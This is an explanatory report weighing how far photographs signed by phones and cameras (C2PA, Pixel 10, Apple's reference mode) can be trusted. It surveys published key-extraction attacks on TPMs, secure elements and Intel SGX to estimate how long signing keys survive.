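These scores are probabilities, whereas the signature check gives a yes or no. Even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose photographers develop 10 million reference images, of which ten are forgeries. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one genuine picture in 100,000 would flag about 100 genuine pictures, so only about one flagged picture in twelve would be a forgery. The running score should help with random errors, which are unlikely to recur repeatedly in pictures from the same phone, but it won't help an honest photographer whose sensor has a fault that shows up in every picture.

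Apple can revoke one photograph or every photograph from one sensor, whereas C2PA mainly revokes certificates. According to Apple's description, quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), each photograph has an identifier, and a revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor produced which photograph. The service never has access to the images. The final check uses a list stored on the recipient's device, so nobody else learns which picture the recipient is looking at.

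This combination is the cleverest part of the design. To revoke a camera's whole output, somebody has to know which pictures it took, but publishing that information could expose an anonymous photographer. A crude public list could also give it away, since 200 photographs that became invalid at the same moment would probably share a camera. Apple says it can revoke a compromised device's pictures without revealing which ones came from the same sensor. (Schneier wrote that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. One of his readers pointed out that Apple's text says the opposite, at least about what an outside observer can do.)

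Copying a sensor's key might be expensive, which would make *F* large in the cost formula, *F*/*n* + *c*. Apple can then keep *n* small by withdrawing that sensor's pictures, including old ones, but only if it notices the fraud.

### One company at every step

Apple certifies the sensor's key, keeps the pairing record, issues both timestamps, runs the servers, judges whether the raw data looks genuine, signs the picture and decides which pictures to revoke. One of Schneier's readers commented that Apple had taken over from photographers the job of vouching for their pictures. Another asked why Apple had not used C2PA, which would let different companies' systems work together.

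Apple responds that it has limited its own power. Experts can inspect the software on its servers, and the servers keep the images hidden from Apple's staff. This is a good answer to the fear that Apple might look at the pictures or secretly alter them. It's less helpful if Apple closes the service, as Nikon did with its own. Photographers would then be left with undeveloped negatives that only Apple's servers were meant to turn into verified pictures.

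The anonymity is also limited. The public can't link a reference image to a phone, but Apple's revocation service has a record linking the image to a sensor, and the pairing record links that sensor to a phone. Apple says the public can't access the revocation record, but that may not be enough for a photographer who fears a government with legal power over Apple. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised a similar concern, that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

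Gregory defends Apple's decision to keep the fraud model private, because publishing its workings would help forgers get past it. That seems right, and companies that detect bank fraud do much the same. But the secrecy may leave honest photographers unable to find out why Apple has rejected their pictures. Gregory also notes that Apple doesn't say whether the model looks for recapture, so the sensor might sign a photograph of a screen.

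The most worrying objection came from another reader of Schneier's blog, who asked what would prevent someone from using revocation against a journalist. An attacker could compromise the journalist's phone so that Apple withdrew all the pictures from it, including genuine evidence of a crime. Apple's promise to protect the photographer's identity does not answer this objection, because the attacker already knows who the photographer is. Revoking pictures one at a time could reduce the damage, but only if Apple can tell which ones are false. If it can't, it must either leave forgeries in circulation or discredit genuine pictures.

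### Who can use it

Reference mode works only with the main camera on the two iPhone 18 Pro models, which start at $1,199. It relies on a new sensor in that camera, so a software update can't bring it to older iPhones, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

The photographer has to switch the mode on before taking the picture. A professional covering a flood can plan for that, but a passer-by who sees a police officer hit someone will probably use whatever mode the phone is already in, and can't add a sensor signature afterwards. The Pixel 10 has an advantage here because its camera app signs every JPEG without any preparation.

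Gregory nevertheless calls Apple's method of capture the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He is judging the design, which he knows from Apple's published account and a briefing from the company. Schneier's post of 7 October mentions neither a successful attack nor an independent test, but it appeared only four weeks after the announcement, so this is almost no evidence of how well the system resists attack. Inspecting the server software can't settle the matter either, because the most important claims are about the sensor. Researchers will have to attack the hardware to test whether the sensor keeps its key secret and leaves the pixels unaltered.

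## The case against reliance, and the case for limited reliance

Google and Apple disagree about where a phone should sign its photographs, but both assume that a well-designed device can resist a dishonest owner. The harshest critics doubt this, while others, including people at a company that co-founded C2PA, accept much of the criticism but still want cameras to sign photographs, as long as nobody treats the signature alone as proof.

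### The owner as the attacker

Encryption usually protects people who trust each other from an outsider. If the photojournalist sends an editor a confidential message, both of them want it to stay secret. Copy protection is harder. A film company sends a customer an encrypted film and a device that can decrypt it, and the company is worried about that same customer. The customer can keep the device for years, open it up and try again after every failed attack.

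Camera makers have the same problem with any forger who buys a signing camera. Android uses the same defence for signed photographs and copy-protected films. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) points out that a phone fails attestation if its owner has openly replaced its system software. Google then refuses to certify the phone's signing keys, and Netflix refuses to send it high-resolution video.

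Buchanan argues that this defence covers too little. An owner who gains control of the phone through a security flaw might not change anything that attestation reports, so the phone still gets its certificates. The key stays in the security chip, but the owner can use it. Buchanan showed this in August 2026 with an AI-generated picture that passed as a Pixel photograph.

Google's remedy is to fix flaws and require phones to install the updates. Buchanan gives two reasons why that isn't enough. Well-funded organisations collect flaws that nobody has reported, so Google has no update to require. Updates also usually can't repair weaknesses in the hardware of phones people already own.

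The history of copy protection is a good reason to expect that somebody will break these devices, but it is weaker evidence of how much the signatures will be worth afterwards. Once one customer has copied a film, the copy can circulate for ever, and the protection on everyone else's device no longer matters for that film. One compromised camera doesn't make the pictures from other cameras false. But a film company can tolerate some piracy as long as enough customers pay, whereas a single forged photograph could do its damage in the afternoon before a vote.

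### The forgers who matter most

Buchanan names governments and mobile forensics companies, which extract data from phones, as the kind of organisations that stockpile unreported flaws, and as "exactly the groups you *don't* want" forging photographs. A government's forgery could do more harm than a prankster's, because fake evidence of an attack on its border could help to start a war.

The argument from cost is weaker against intelligence agencies. A high *F*, the initial cost of finding a way to forge signatures, deters pranksters. But an intelligence agency may already have paid for a way into the same phones to read people's messages, in which case using it for forgery could cost almost nothing extra.

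Private fraud can justify the expense too. In *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, slides from 2024, the forensic analyst Krawetz lists insurance, banking and shipping among the industries that have to deal with false pictures. Krawetz, who later worked on the study by Golaszewski and colleagues, dismisses entrance fees and other cost barriers on the grounds that fraud is a billion-dollar industry. A method too expensive for one fake photograph of a dented car might pay for itself over a thousand insurance claims.

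One reply is that most people who post fakes are neither spies nor organised criminals. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, Goedecke expects technically skilled users to extract keys from their devices or use them to sign whatever they like, but still thinks C2PA could hold back much of the AI-made material because most users won't attempt such attacks. That seems right about the number of fakes, but Buchanan is worried about the harm done by a few of them. Unskilled users also wouldn't need to carry out the attacks themselves, because one skilled person could sell signed forgeries to any number of them.

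### A fake with a valid signature

The critics' most troubling claim is that signing could make some fakes harder to debunk. Krawetz argues that an expert who finds signs of editing in an unsigned file can simply say that somebody altered it. If the file has a valid C2PA signature, the expert also has to persuade people that the signature is untrustworthy, that the tamper detection failed and that hundreds of companies are wrong about C2PA. Krawetz also predicts that ordinary users "will blindly trust C2PA".

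Krawetz's slides contain no measurements to support that prediction. IPTC found a credential on only about one image in 450, so most people have had little chance to develop blind trust in credentials. The danger would grow if signatures proved right for years, because viewers would have good reason to stop checking, and a forger who had kept a working method in reserve could then exploit their trust.

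Young and colleagues describe a paradox in AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a picture is synthetic. The better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and the more harm it does when it misses a fake. The same reasoning applies to cameras that sign their photographs.

One of Krawetz's complaints has lost some force. The 2024 slides announced a live demonstration of how to make an "authenticated" forgery in under a minute. Goedecke later downloaded a forged image that Krawetz had presented as a worst case and found that it now produces a warning that its signer is not trusted. Goedecke thinks Krawetz was right at the time and that the official trust list has since fixed the problem. However, the list does not protect against a forgery signed by a camera that is on it.

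### "Broken" and "not yet"

The critics reach different conclusions. Buchanan says that C2PA on Android is "broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched". Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but say that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses, in which they include financial disclosures.

Buchanan's verdict covers only Android, which he chose because Google's Pixel Camera app had the highest security grade. Writing two weeks before Apple announced its design, he expected Apple's control of both hardware and software to give it a significant advantage, perhaps leaving photographs of screens as the easiest attack. He reports that his original hardware attack stopped working on a cheap Samsung phone after a security update. His verdict, "cannot be realistically patched", is therefore a judgement about the phones people own and what their makers are likely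 to do. It may well be correct, but it doesn't prove that a resistant phone is impossible to build.

The university team finds most of its faults in the standard and in the software that checks files. Besides the two security claims that C2PA makes, the researchers argue that any system of this kind needs three more properties:

- the camera and the validator should agree on the timestamp;
- validators with the same version of the standard and the same trust lists should reach the same verdict;
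- validators should detect a change to any part of the file, including the ordinary metadata.

In the team's tests, C2PA fell short on all of these. The researchers want mandatory revocation checks, timestamps that nobody can swap, independent security audits and more careful public claims. C2PA could make nearly all of these changes by rewriting its documents and tightening its certification.

So C2PA could satisfy the university team on almost every point without answering Buchanan's objection, because a stricter validator would still accept a false picture signed by a genuine phone until somebody noticed. But even a phone whose security nobody could break would be of limited use if two validators disagreed about its photographs.

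Someone who accepts only the university team's criticism should wait for better rules and keep C2PA out of law and regulation until then. The team warns that early adoption could make misinformation worse, since people may trust false pictures and dismiss genuine ones. But if Buchanan is right, there is no reason to think that waiting will help the phones already in use.

### What Microsoft means by high confidence

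The case for limited reliance comes mainly from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA in 2021 and has a strong interest in its success. In February 2026 the company published the report by Young and colleagues, which examines signed manifests, invisible watermarks and fingerprints. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect. A fingerprint is a short summary of how a picture looks, which a company keeps in a database to recognise similar copies.

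The report's central idea is high-confidence authentication, the ability to verify with certainty, under defined conditions, what a file's credential says about its origin and edits. Young and colleagues worked through what a checker might find if a company used all three methods on a picture that it had made and signed in a secure data centre. They identified 60 combinations of results, of which 20 justified high confidence. Those 20 come down to two situations:

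1. The manifest is present and valid, and its hash matches the file.
2. The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

If a website removes a picture's manifest, the watermark can be used to recover it. But if the website has also compressed the picture again, as many do, the hash no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence. A fingerprint match alone never gives high confidence, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

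"High confidence" covers two separate conclusions here. In both situations, the recipient can be confident that the file is the one somebody signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues affirm the accuracy of those statements only for a picture that its signer both generated and signed online, with Microsoft as their example. Microsoft can know that a picture is synthetic because its own servers made it. A photograph of a flooded street has to start in a camera, so the strongest form of authentication in the report suits AI-made pictures much better than real ones.

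### The data centre and the camera

Young and colleagues trust data centres largely because of who runs them. The administrators of a signing service want it to work properly and can protect both the keys and the software that writes the manifests. On a personal computer, the owner can replace or alter any program, including the one that describes how a picture was made.

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the report, therefore concludes that high-confidence results "aren't feasible" when a conventional offline device adds the provenance. It considers a secure enclave, a protected area in the hardware, essential for making such a device more trustworthy. (Microsoft sells cloud computing, so the preference for data centres suits its business, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.)

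An enclave would have to store the key and also assemble and sign the manifest itself, so that an attacker can't replace the program that does this. Young and colleagues say existing technology can do both. They are less comfortable about what goes into the enclave, which is the weakness Apple's sensor signing is meant to address.

The word "conventional" does not rule out better devices. Young and colleagues call the problem relatively tractable on phones, citing Google's account of the Pixel 10 and relying on Android to detect when an owner has removed its restrictions. Buchanan attacked that assumption seven months after the date on their report. Their optimism about phones now needs a large qualification, though their caution about cameras and PCs still looks sound.

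Young and colleagues want secure signing to become widely available on ordinary devices, not confined to data centres, because people who photograph dangerous events may have no connection or may not want to send their pictures to a company's server. They worry that weak signatures will damage the reputation of strong ones. From 2028, Californian law will require makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state to offer users a way to embed provenance data, which will probably bring many more devices of uneven quality into use.

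To limit the damage, they suggest that developers of checking tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to forensic specialists who know how the methods fail. They also want developers to explore ways to warn viewers when a signature comes from a low-security device. Such warnings are sensible, but they require a certificate that describes the device correctly. A phone whose owner has secretly broken its security would still carry the certificate of a secure one.

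### One piece of evidence among several

Gregory came to signed photographs from a different direction. About fifteen years ago, he and colleagues at WITNESS began building their own tools for trustworthy capture, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. For a witness in that position, a signature is useful even if a government could forge one, because it makes a lazy denial harder to sustain. Gregory also treats the ability to recover from a break as one of the main merits of Apple's design, which implies that he expects breaks to happen. (Young and colleagues thank Gregory for his advice, so the two sources are not entirely independent.)

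Probability gives a way to work out how much weight a signature deserves. Let *g* be the share of genuine pictures of a certain kind that carry a valid signature, and *f* the share of fakes that do. On seeing a valid signature, an editor should update as follows:

odds after = odds before × *g*/*f*,

where the odds are those of the picture being genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the genuine pictures reaching a news desk are signed, but only one ordinary fake in 2,000. Then *g*/*f* is 0.5/0.0005 = 1,000. An editor who began with even odds would now put them at 1,000 to 1.

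Now suppose that 1% of the fakes come from an organisation that can sign anything. The share of fakes that are signed rises to about 0.0105, and *g*/*f* falls to about 48. If half of the fakes come from such an organisation, as might happen with pictures of a disputed border attack, *g*/*f* is about 1 and the editor learns almost nothing from the signature. A valid signature from the same camera can therefore be strong evidence that a picture of a local flood is genuine but very weak evidence for a picture of a war.

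Other evidence can make up the difference. The editor could call the photographer, look for other people's pictures of the same street, or check the weather. If these checks are independent, their ratios multiply, so two modest pieces of evidence can together be worth more than one strong piece. The ratios don't multiply if the same forger can defeat both checks. Young and colleagues expect states and organised criminals to be able to remove or undermine every method they studied, and images from an open-source generator may have no watermark to remove.

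The additional technical checks also make mistakes. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. If such a detector erred equally often on real and generated pictures, a "genuine" verdict would be 19 times as likely for a real picture as for a generated one (0.95/0.05 = 19), which is useful but far from decisive evidence.

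A watermark and a signed manifest can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced AI-made images that carried both a watermark identifying them as synthetic and a valid manifest describing only human editing. Each check passed on its own, but by comparing the two results the researchers classified all 3,500 test images correctly. They signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves, so a validator using C2PA's trust list should have reported the manifests as valid but not trusted. They also knew which watermark to look for and did not test attempts to remove it. The experiment still supports checking both signals, because a person who looked only at the manifest would have missed the contradiction.

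Attackers can also use these tools against a genuine picture. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Young imagines a real photograph of a sports crowd in which 80% of the people are cheering for the home team. A rival supporter uses AI to make one trivial change in a corner, and checking tools then label the picture as AI-generated. Showing viewers which part was edited would help them see that the crowd was real.

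Goedecke argues that C2PA will work only when every camera signs by default and websites keep the credentials, so that an unsigned photograph becomes rare and suspicious. Young and colleagues worry that this suspicion would hurt people such as someone who records an atrocity on a device that can't sign. That person may find it harder to be believed as signatures become more successful at exposing ordinary fakes.

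### Where the four views part

Some of the disagreement is about how long a key can stay secret inside a device that an attacker owns. Google relies on a highly rated security chip, while Goedecke expects skilled users to extract keys eventually. Apple has planned for failure by designing its system so that a sensor's key is not enough without the matching Secure Enclave. Buchanan accepts that the Pixel's chip stops an attacker from copying its keys, so evidence that such chips resist attacks well would support Google but would not refute his argument.

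The sources also disagree about whether a forger needs the key at all. Buchanan says no, and Microsoft says much the same about PCs in its report. Lynch and Hanna rely on attestation and prompt updates to keep a forger from misusing the key on a phone. Apple considers signing after capture the underlying mistake and says a viewer cannot detect when it has failed. Krawetz suggests in his slides that forgers would respond to signing hardware by replacing parts or feeding in false data, which challenges Apple's design as well as Google's.

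The parties also disagree about whether revocation can repair a security break. Apple and Gregory rely heavily on withdrawing trust from a compromised camera. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that revocation protects nobody if validators don't check for it. Buchanan's argument raises another problem. If every phone of one model shares a flaw, the maker must choose between revoking only the few compromised phones it has identified and revoking honest owners' phones too.

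Young and colleagues disagree with Buchanan less about the facts than about which forgers a camera's signature must stop to count as a success. Both accept that a capable state can defeat these methods. Young and colleagues think signatures are worthwhile anyway if they stop many lesser forgers and if viewers know their limits. Buchanan judges the same cameras by the few forgers who could do the most harm.

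## How long do keys survive in security chips and processor enclaves?

Google trusts a security chip to keep its keys from the phone's owner, while Goedecke expects skilled owners to get such keys out eventually. Signing cameras are too new to show who is right, but computers have had security chips for about twenty years, and researchers have openly attacked those chips for most of that time. They have extracted keys from TPMs, secure elements and trusted execution environments, the same broad types of hardware that phone and camera makers use. Some attacks took months of laboratory work, and others needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

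### Four kinds of weakness

The most direct approach is physical probing, which means opening a chip and reading the secret from its circuits. At the Black Hat security conference in February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky described how he had done this, over months of skilled work, to an Infineon chip from a family that computer makers used as TPMs. Probing can destroy the chip, but that matters little to someone who bought the device and wants only its key. *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, an account of Intel hardware by the security company Positive Technologies, notes that an attacker who reads unencrypted keys from a chip's permanent memory can impersonate the destroyed chip online. Intel encrypts such keys before writing them into the chip.

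A security chip can't protect a private key that outsiders can calculate. An RSA key pair is made from two large secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out those primes from their product, which is public. In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in the way Infineon's security chips chose their primes. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) explains that the primes had a special structure, which let an attacker recover a private key from the public key alone. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* reported that the flaw affected TPMs in millions of computers, as well as smart cards and security tokens from several makers. Yubico, which makes login tokens, told its customers that RSA keys they had generated elsewhere and loaded onto a token were safe.

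*TPM-FAIL* itself is about side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal that varies with a secret, such as the time a calculation takes, the power it uses or the radio waves it gives off. Digital signatures are especially sensitive to such leaks. In the widely used ECDSA method, a device with private key *d* signs a hash *h* by choosing a fresh secret number *k*, deriving a public value *r* from it, and computing

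*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *n* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Everything in the equation except *k* and *d* is public, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can solve the equation for *d*. Small hints about *k* from many signatures can be enough too.

Moghimi and colleagues found that two TPMs leaked information about their keys through timing. With administrator access to the computer, they recovered a key from Intel's firmware TPM within four minutes and one from a separate STMicroelectronics chip in about 80. They also recovered a key from a server's Intel TPM over a local network in a little over five hours. None of this required special equipment. Intel released a firmware update in November 2019, nine months after the researchers reported the flaw. STMicroelectronics had a corrected version of its chip within four months.

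Fault injection means disturbing a chip at the right moment, for instance by briefly changing its supply voltage, to cause an error that an attacker can exploit. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, used it against the firmware TPMs of AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. A firmware TPM is software running in a trusted execution environment, so a break in that environment exposes the whole TPM. With about $195 of equipment and two to three hours of physical access to the computer, an attacker could obtain everything the TPM stored, including keys that should never have left it. A strong PIN still protected disks encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker, but the TPM no longer added any protection.

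The researchers reported their findings to AMD and Microsoft. Some of them had helped publish the underlying hardware weakness in 2021, and it could still be exploited two years later. They cite a different flaw in AMD's older Zen 1 and Zen+ processors, one that AMD can't fix because it is in read-only memory.

### EUCLEAK

A secure element ought to be harder to break than any of these firmware TPMs. Its makers keep it simple so that less can go wrong, and independent laboratories test it under Common Criteria, the scheme that gave Google's Titan M2 its AVA_VAN.5 rating. Those tests can still miss serious flaws. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024), of the French security company NinjaLab, extracted a signing key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token built around an Infineon secure element.

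The flaw was in Infineon's own ECDSA code. The time one step of the calculation took depended on *k*, and Roche could measure it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised *k* with a random number to protect it from such measurements, but the number was too short. Roche estimates that the flaw had been there for more than 14 years. During that time the affected chips and code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, for the others.

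Roche started looking for the flaw on a smart card with a similar Infineon chip, because he could load it with keys he already knew. He spotted the suspicious timing in early 2022, built an attack in 2023 that didn't work, and "definitely closed" the project that summer. He reopened it in early 2024 and had extracted a key from the YubiKey by April. His equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that he thinks he could have done without.

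Once the method worked, each further key took a few minutes of measurements on an opened token and then about a day of computing, which Roche thought more engineering could cut to less than an hour. In the formula for the average cost of a forgery, *F*/*n* + *c*, nearly all of the cost would be in *F*, the cost of finding a method. Publishing the method lowers *F* for everyone else. In late 2024 the security company NCC Group took on a request to duplicate the attack, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how its team succeeded.

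Infineon had a working fix by 26 July 2024, about three months after Roche reported the flaw. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's code with its own and began shipping the new version in May. Neither change helped people who owned older tokens, because nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after it leaves the factory. According to Roche, the Infineon code also can't be updated in the vast majority of devices that contain it.

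In March 2025, Roche gave an update in conference slides also titled *EUCLEAK* (2025). Infineon had still made no public statement. Its newer chip families had corrected code, but Roche knew of no corrected version for the oldest family, which includes the chip in the affected YubiKeys.

### What a certificate is worth

Suppose each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding this flaw, a figure invented for illustration. The probability of all 80 missing it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. So either the chance per evaluation was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. The second explanation is very plausible, since many of the evaluations covered closely related chips with versions of the same code, and a laboratory may look less hard at something that other evaluators have already passed.

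The laboratories even had an advantage over Roche, because evaluators can read the source code and he could not.

The vulnerable STMicroelectronics chip in *TPM-FAIL* was certified under both Common Criteria and the American standard FIPS 140-2, and the Common Criteria requirements for TPMs explicitly include resistance to timing attacks. Moghimi and colleagues called this the second time, after ROCA, that Common Criteria had failed to provide the expected security, and EUCLEAK is a third. Moghimi's team recommended an evaluation process that keeps evolving, since a laboratory can only test for the attacks it knows about.

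*TPM-FAIL* also reported in 2019 that an Infineon TPM's signing time varied, but found no way to exploit this. Five years later, Roche broke Infineon's signing code by exploiting a timing variation, using a probe placed just above the chip. The two variations may have had the same cause, but neither study establishes this.

A good certificate is still useful evidence. It means that skilled people with inside information tried to break the chip for a limited time and failed, so a quick and cheap extraction is unlikely. Roche advises people to keep using the affected tokens, and strongly prefers a vulnerable secure element to a product without one. The Titan M2's rating is likewise a good reason to expect that stealing a key from a Pixel 10 will be difficult, but it doesn't guarantee that this will stay true for the life of the phone.

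(Roche's company had an earlier success with a Google product. In 2021 NinjaLab reported a way to copy a key from the Titan Security Key after about ten hours with the device. Despite the name, this is a login token with a chip from the manufacturer NXP, not the Titan M2.)

### How Intel renews its keys

Intel's SGX protects ordinary programs inside a general-purpose processor, which is far more complicated than a secure element, a chip that only stores keys and signs things. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, traces SGX's design to copy protection on desktop computers, so Intel, like a camera maker, originally had to treat the machine's owner as the attacker.

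Researchers soon broke SGX's protections. In 2018, Foreshadow could read SGX's protected memory. In 2020, SGAxe obtained the keys that a processor uses to sign its attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. Both attacks worked through software.

Intel could recover from these breaks because it can replace the keys without replacing the processor. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, each processor receives a unique, permanent root key in the factory and derives a certification key from it. Intel signs the certification key, which is then used to certify the keys that sign attestations.

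The derivation also takes in a version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a serious flaw. Write *R* for the root key and *v* for the version. In simplified form, the processor computes

*K*ᵥ = *f*(*R*, *v*),

where *f* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. Suppose attackers exploit a software flaw and steal the key for version 7. Intel fixes the flaw and moves to version 8. The updated processor now derives a new key, which the attackers can't calculate from the old one, and Intel certifies it. Anyone who relies on attestations can then reject those from version 7.

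This is a much better remedy than buying a new token, which is what owners of old YubiKeys have to do. But it works only if the people who check attestations reject the old version. According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, the 2022 study SGX.Fail found that vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after the flaws became public.

Renewal also fails if the attacker has the root key. Positive Technologies describes this problem in a similar scheme used by Intel's management engine, a separate controller built into Intel's hardware. Anyone with the root keys can also calculate the derived keys for every future version, so there is no way to recover on that hardware.

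AMD may have a comparable problem. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's counterpart technology for servers, cites a 2026 paper whose title begins "Insecure Despite Proven Updated". That paper is about using software alone to extract the root seed of an attestation key from one generation of AMD processors.

### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that get past Intel's protection by attaching a small device to a server's memory. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, extended the approach to current machines.

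In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for such an attack for less than $1,000, using parts from second-hand marketplaces. Earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. They say that a computer hobbyist could do the same. WireTap also cost less than $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The post gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail, while an article quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes. These times are for carrying out an attack that somebody has already worked out, so they belong to *c* and not to *F*.

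Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from an Intel server whose official status was "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. They could then sign any attestation for any computer. They also passed the check for Nvidia's protected AI processors while running programs with no protection, by presenting an attestation from somebody else's machine.

The weakness comes from a design compromise. Intel's first version of SGX, for PCs, encrypted memory more strongly but could protect at most 512 megabytes of it. To raise that limit to a terabyte, Intel adopted a simpler method, in which the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can tell when data at that place repeats. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix this in existing processors with an update. It could certify new keys for an affected server, but the server's owner could presumably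 extract those in the same way.

In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to an engineer at Ritual, AMD took the same view and planned no update.

Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand attackers with physical access. One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, replied that enclaves mainly protect against malicious software on the same machine and prove what is running. He argued that to resist physical attack, a system needs the tamper protection found in hardware security modules, the specialised machines that banks and certificate authorities use to guard keys.

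Intel's position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre. The engineer at Ritual says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, so an outsider would find it hard to tamper with a server there. Intel's position is much less reasonable for the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues studied, which let anybody join with their own server. Since the attack, several of those networks have started to check where a processor is, or to accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings.

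Camera makers can't use that remedy. Photographers need to carry their cameras with them, and a maker that put physical attacks by the owner out of scope would not be protecting against forgers who tamper with their own cameras.

### The wrapping key of 2026

In the latest report about SGX, Mark Ermolov, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies, announced on 26 August 2024 that he had extracted SGX root keys from an older and cheaper kind of Intel processor. Intel (2024) replied that the keys were still encrypted and therefore useless without another key. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* found no real disagreement on this point. Ermolov did not have the Global Wrapping Key needed to decrypt the root keys.

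On 31 March 2026 he announced that he had "extracted the Global Wrapping Key from an instance of Intel Gemini ..." (quoted in Intel, 2026). Gemini Lake is a family of low-power processors for inexpensive computers.

Each processor's own SGX keys are in its fuses, the tiny links that the factory burns through to store data permanently. These keys are encrypted, and according to Mithril Security, the wrapping key that decrypts them is part of the processor's circuitry. Some accounts seem to confuse the two kinds of key when they describe the extraction as reading a root key from the fuses.

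The word "global" suggests that many processors share the wrapping key, so extracting it once could remove a layer of protection from all of them. But an attacker would still have to obtain the encrypted keys from each machine separately. Intel made this point in 2024, when it said that even a decrypted key would apply only to the system under attack.

Intel plays down the new result, saying that the work builds on flaws it had already addressed, some dating back to 2017, and that Ermolov had earlier described testing machines that lacked the latest fixes and that their makers had not configured properly. This is reassuring for an honest owner, who can install the fixes, but less so when the owner is the attacker, who can look for a badly configured machine and leave it as it is. Intel said it would change its attestation service to refer to a security advisory for the affected processors,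 and a later Intel notice calls the first of these changes "informational".

Unmitigated Risk quotes Ermolov's conclusion that "the HW Root of Trust approach is not unshakable" and adds that hardware roots of trust stay secure only for a limited time. That is a fair warning, though nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

### What this says about cameras

The cases differ greatly in what an attacker needed and what the maker could do afterwards.

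| Attack | Access | Time with the device | Equipment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA, 2017 | Public key only | None | Computing time | New keys, generated another way |
| TPM-FAIL, Intel, 2019 | Software or network | 4 minutes to 5 hours | None | Firmware update |
| TPM-FAIL, STMicroelectronics, 2019 | Software, as administrator | 80 minutes | None | Corrected version of the chip |
| faulTPM, 2023 | Opened computer | 2 to 3 hours | About $195 | Strong PIN limits the harm to encrypted disks |
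| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Opened token | A few minutes | €10,000 to €40,000 | Corrected code, mostly in new devices only |
| WireTap, 2025 | Opened server | Under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | No update possible |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Opened server | About 15 minutes | Under $1,000 | No update possible |

The time between a product's launch and its public break also varied, from about two years for the newest Intel servers that Chuang and colleagues attacked to six for the YubiKey 5 and eight for Gemini Lake. People keep cameras that long, and they keep photographs much longer.

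These figures come only from products that somebody broke, so they don't show the life expectancy of a typical chip. Failed attacks rarely lead to a paper. If Roche had left his project closed in 2023, nobody outside NinjaLab would have known that the YubiKey had survived an attempt. *TPM-FAIL* is unusual in reporting both outcomes. Its attacks recovered keys from TPMs made by Intel and STMicroelectronics but failed on those made by Infineon and Nuvoton. That is a small sample, and Infineon's good result did not last.

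Secrecy causes an error in the other direction, because an intelligence agency or a criminal group that can extract keys has a strong reason to hide it. Some hardware with no known break may therefore have been compromised.

For cameras, the lack of published key extractions is weak evidence. Suppose that a competent team ever studies only one in ten flawed camera models, and that it succeeds half of the time. Then 95% of the flawed models would have no published break. Since no sound model would have one either, the absence of a break multiplies the odds that a camera is sound by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Now take a processor that attracts so many researchers that a serious flaw would come to light nine times in ten. If it has a clean record, the odds go up by a factor of ten. (All these numbers are invented, but signing cameras have certainly had far less attention than SGX.)

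Money is one reason for the difference. Intel pays for reports of flaws, and it rewarded Moghimi and colleagues for three. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attack on a system that handles millions of dollars a month. Infineon's chips are in passports and in devices that store cryptocurrency. A key from a signing camera has been worth much less so far, which keeps researchers and criminals away. That could change quickly if courts or insurers began to treat signed photographs as proof.

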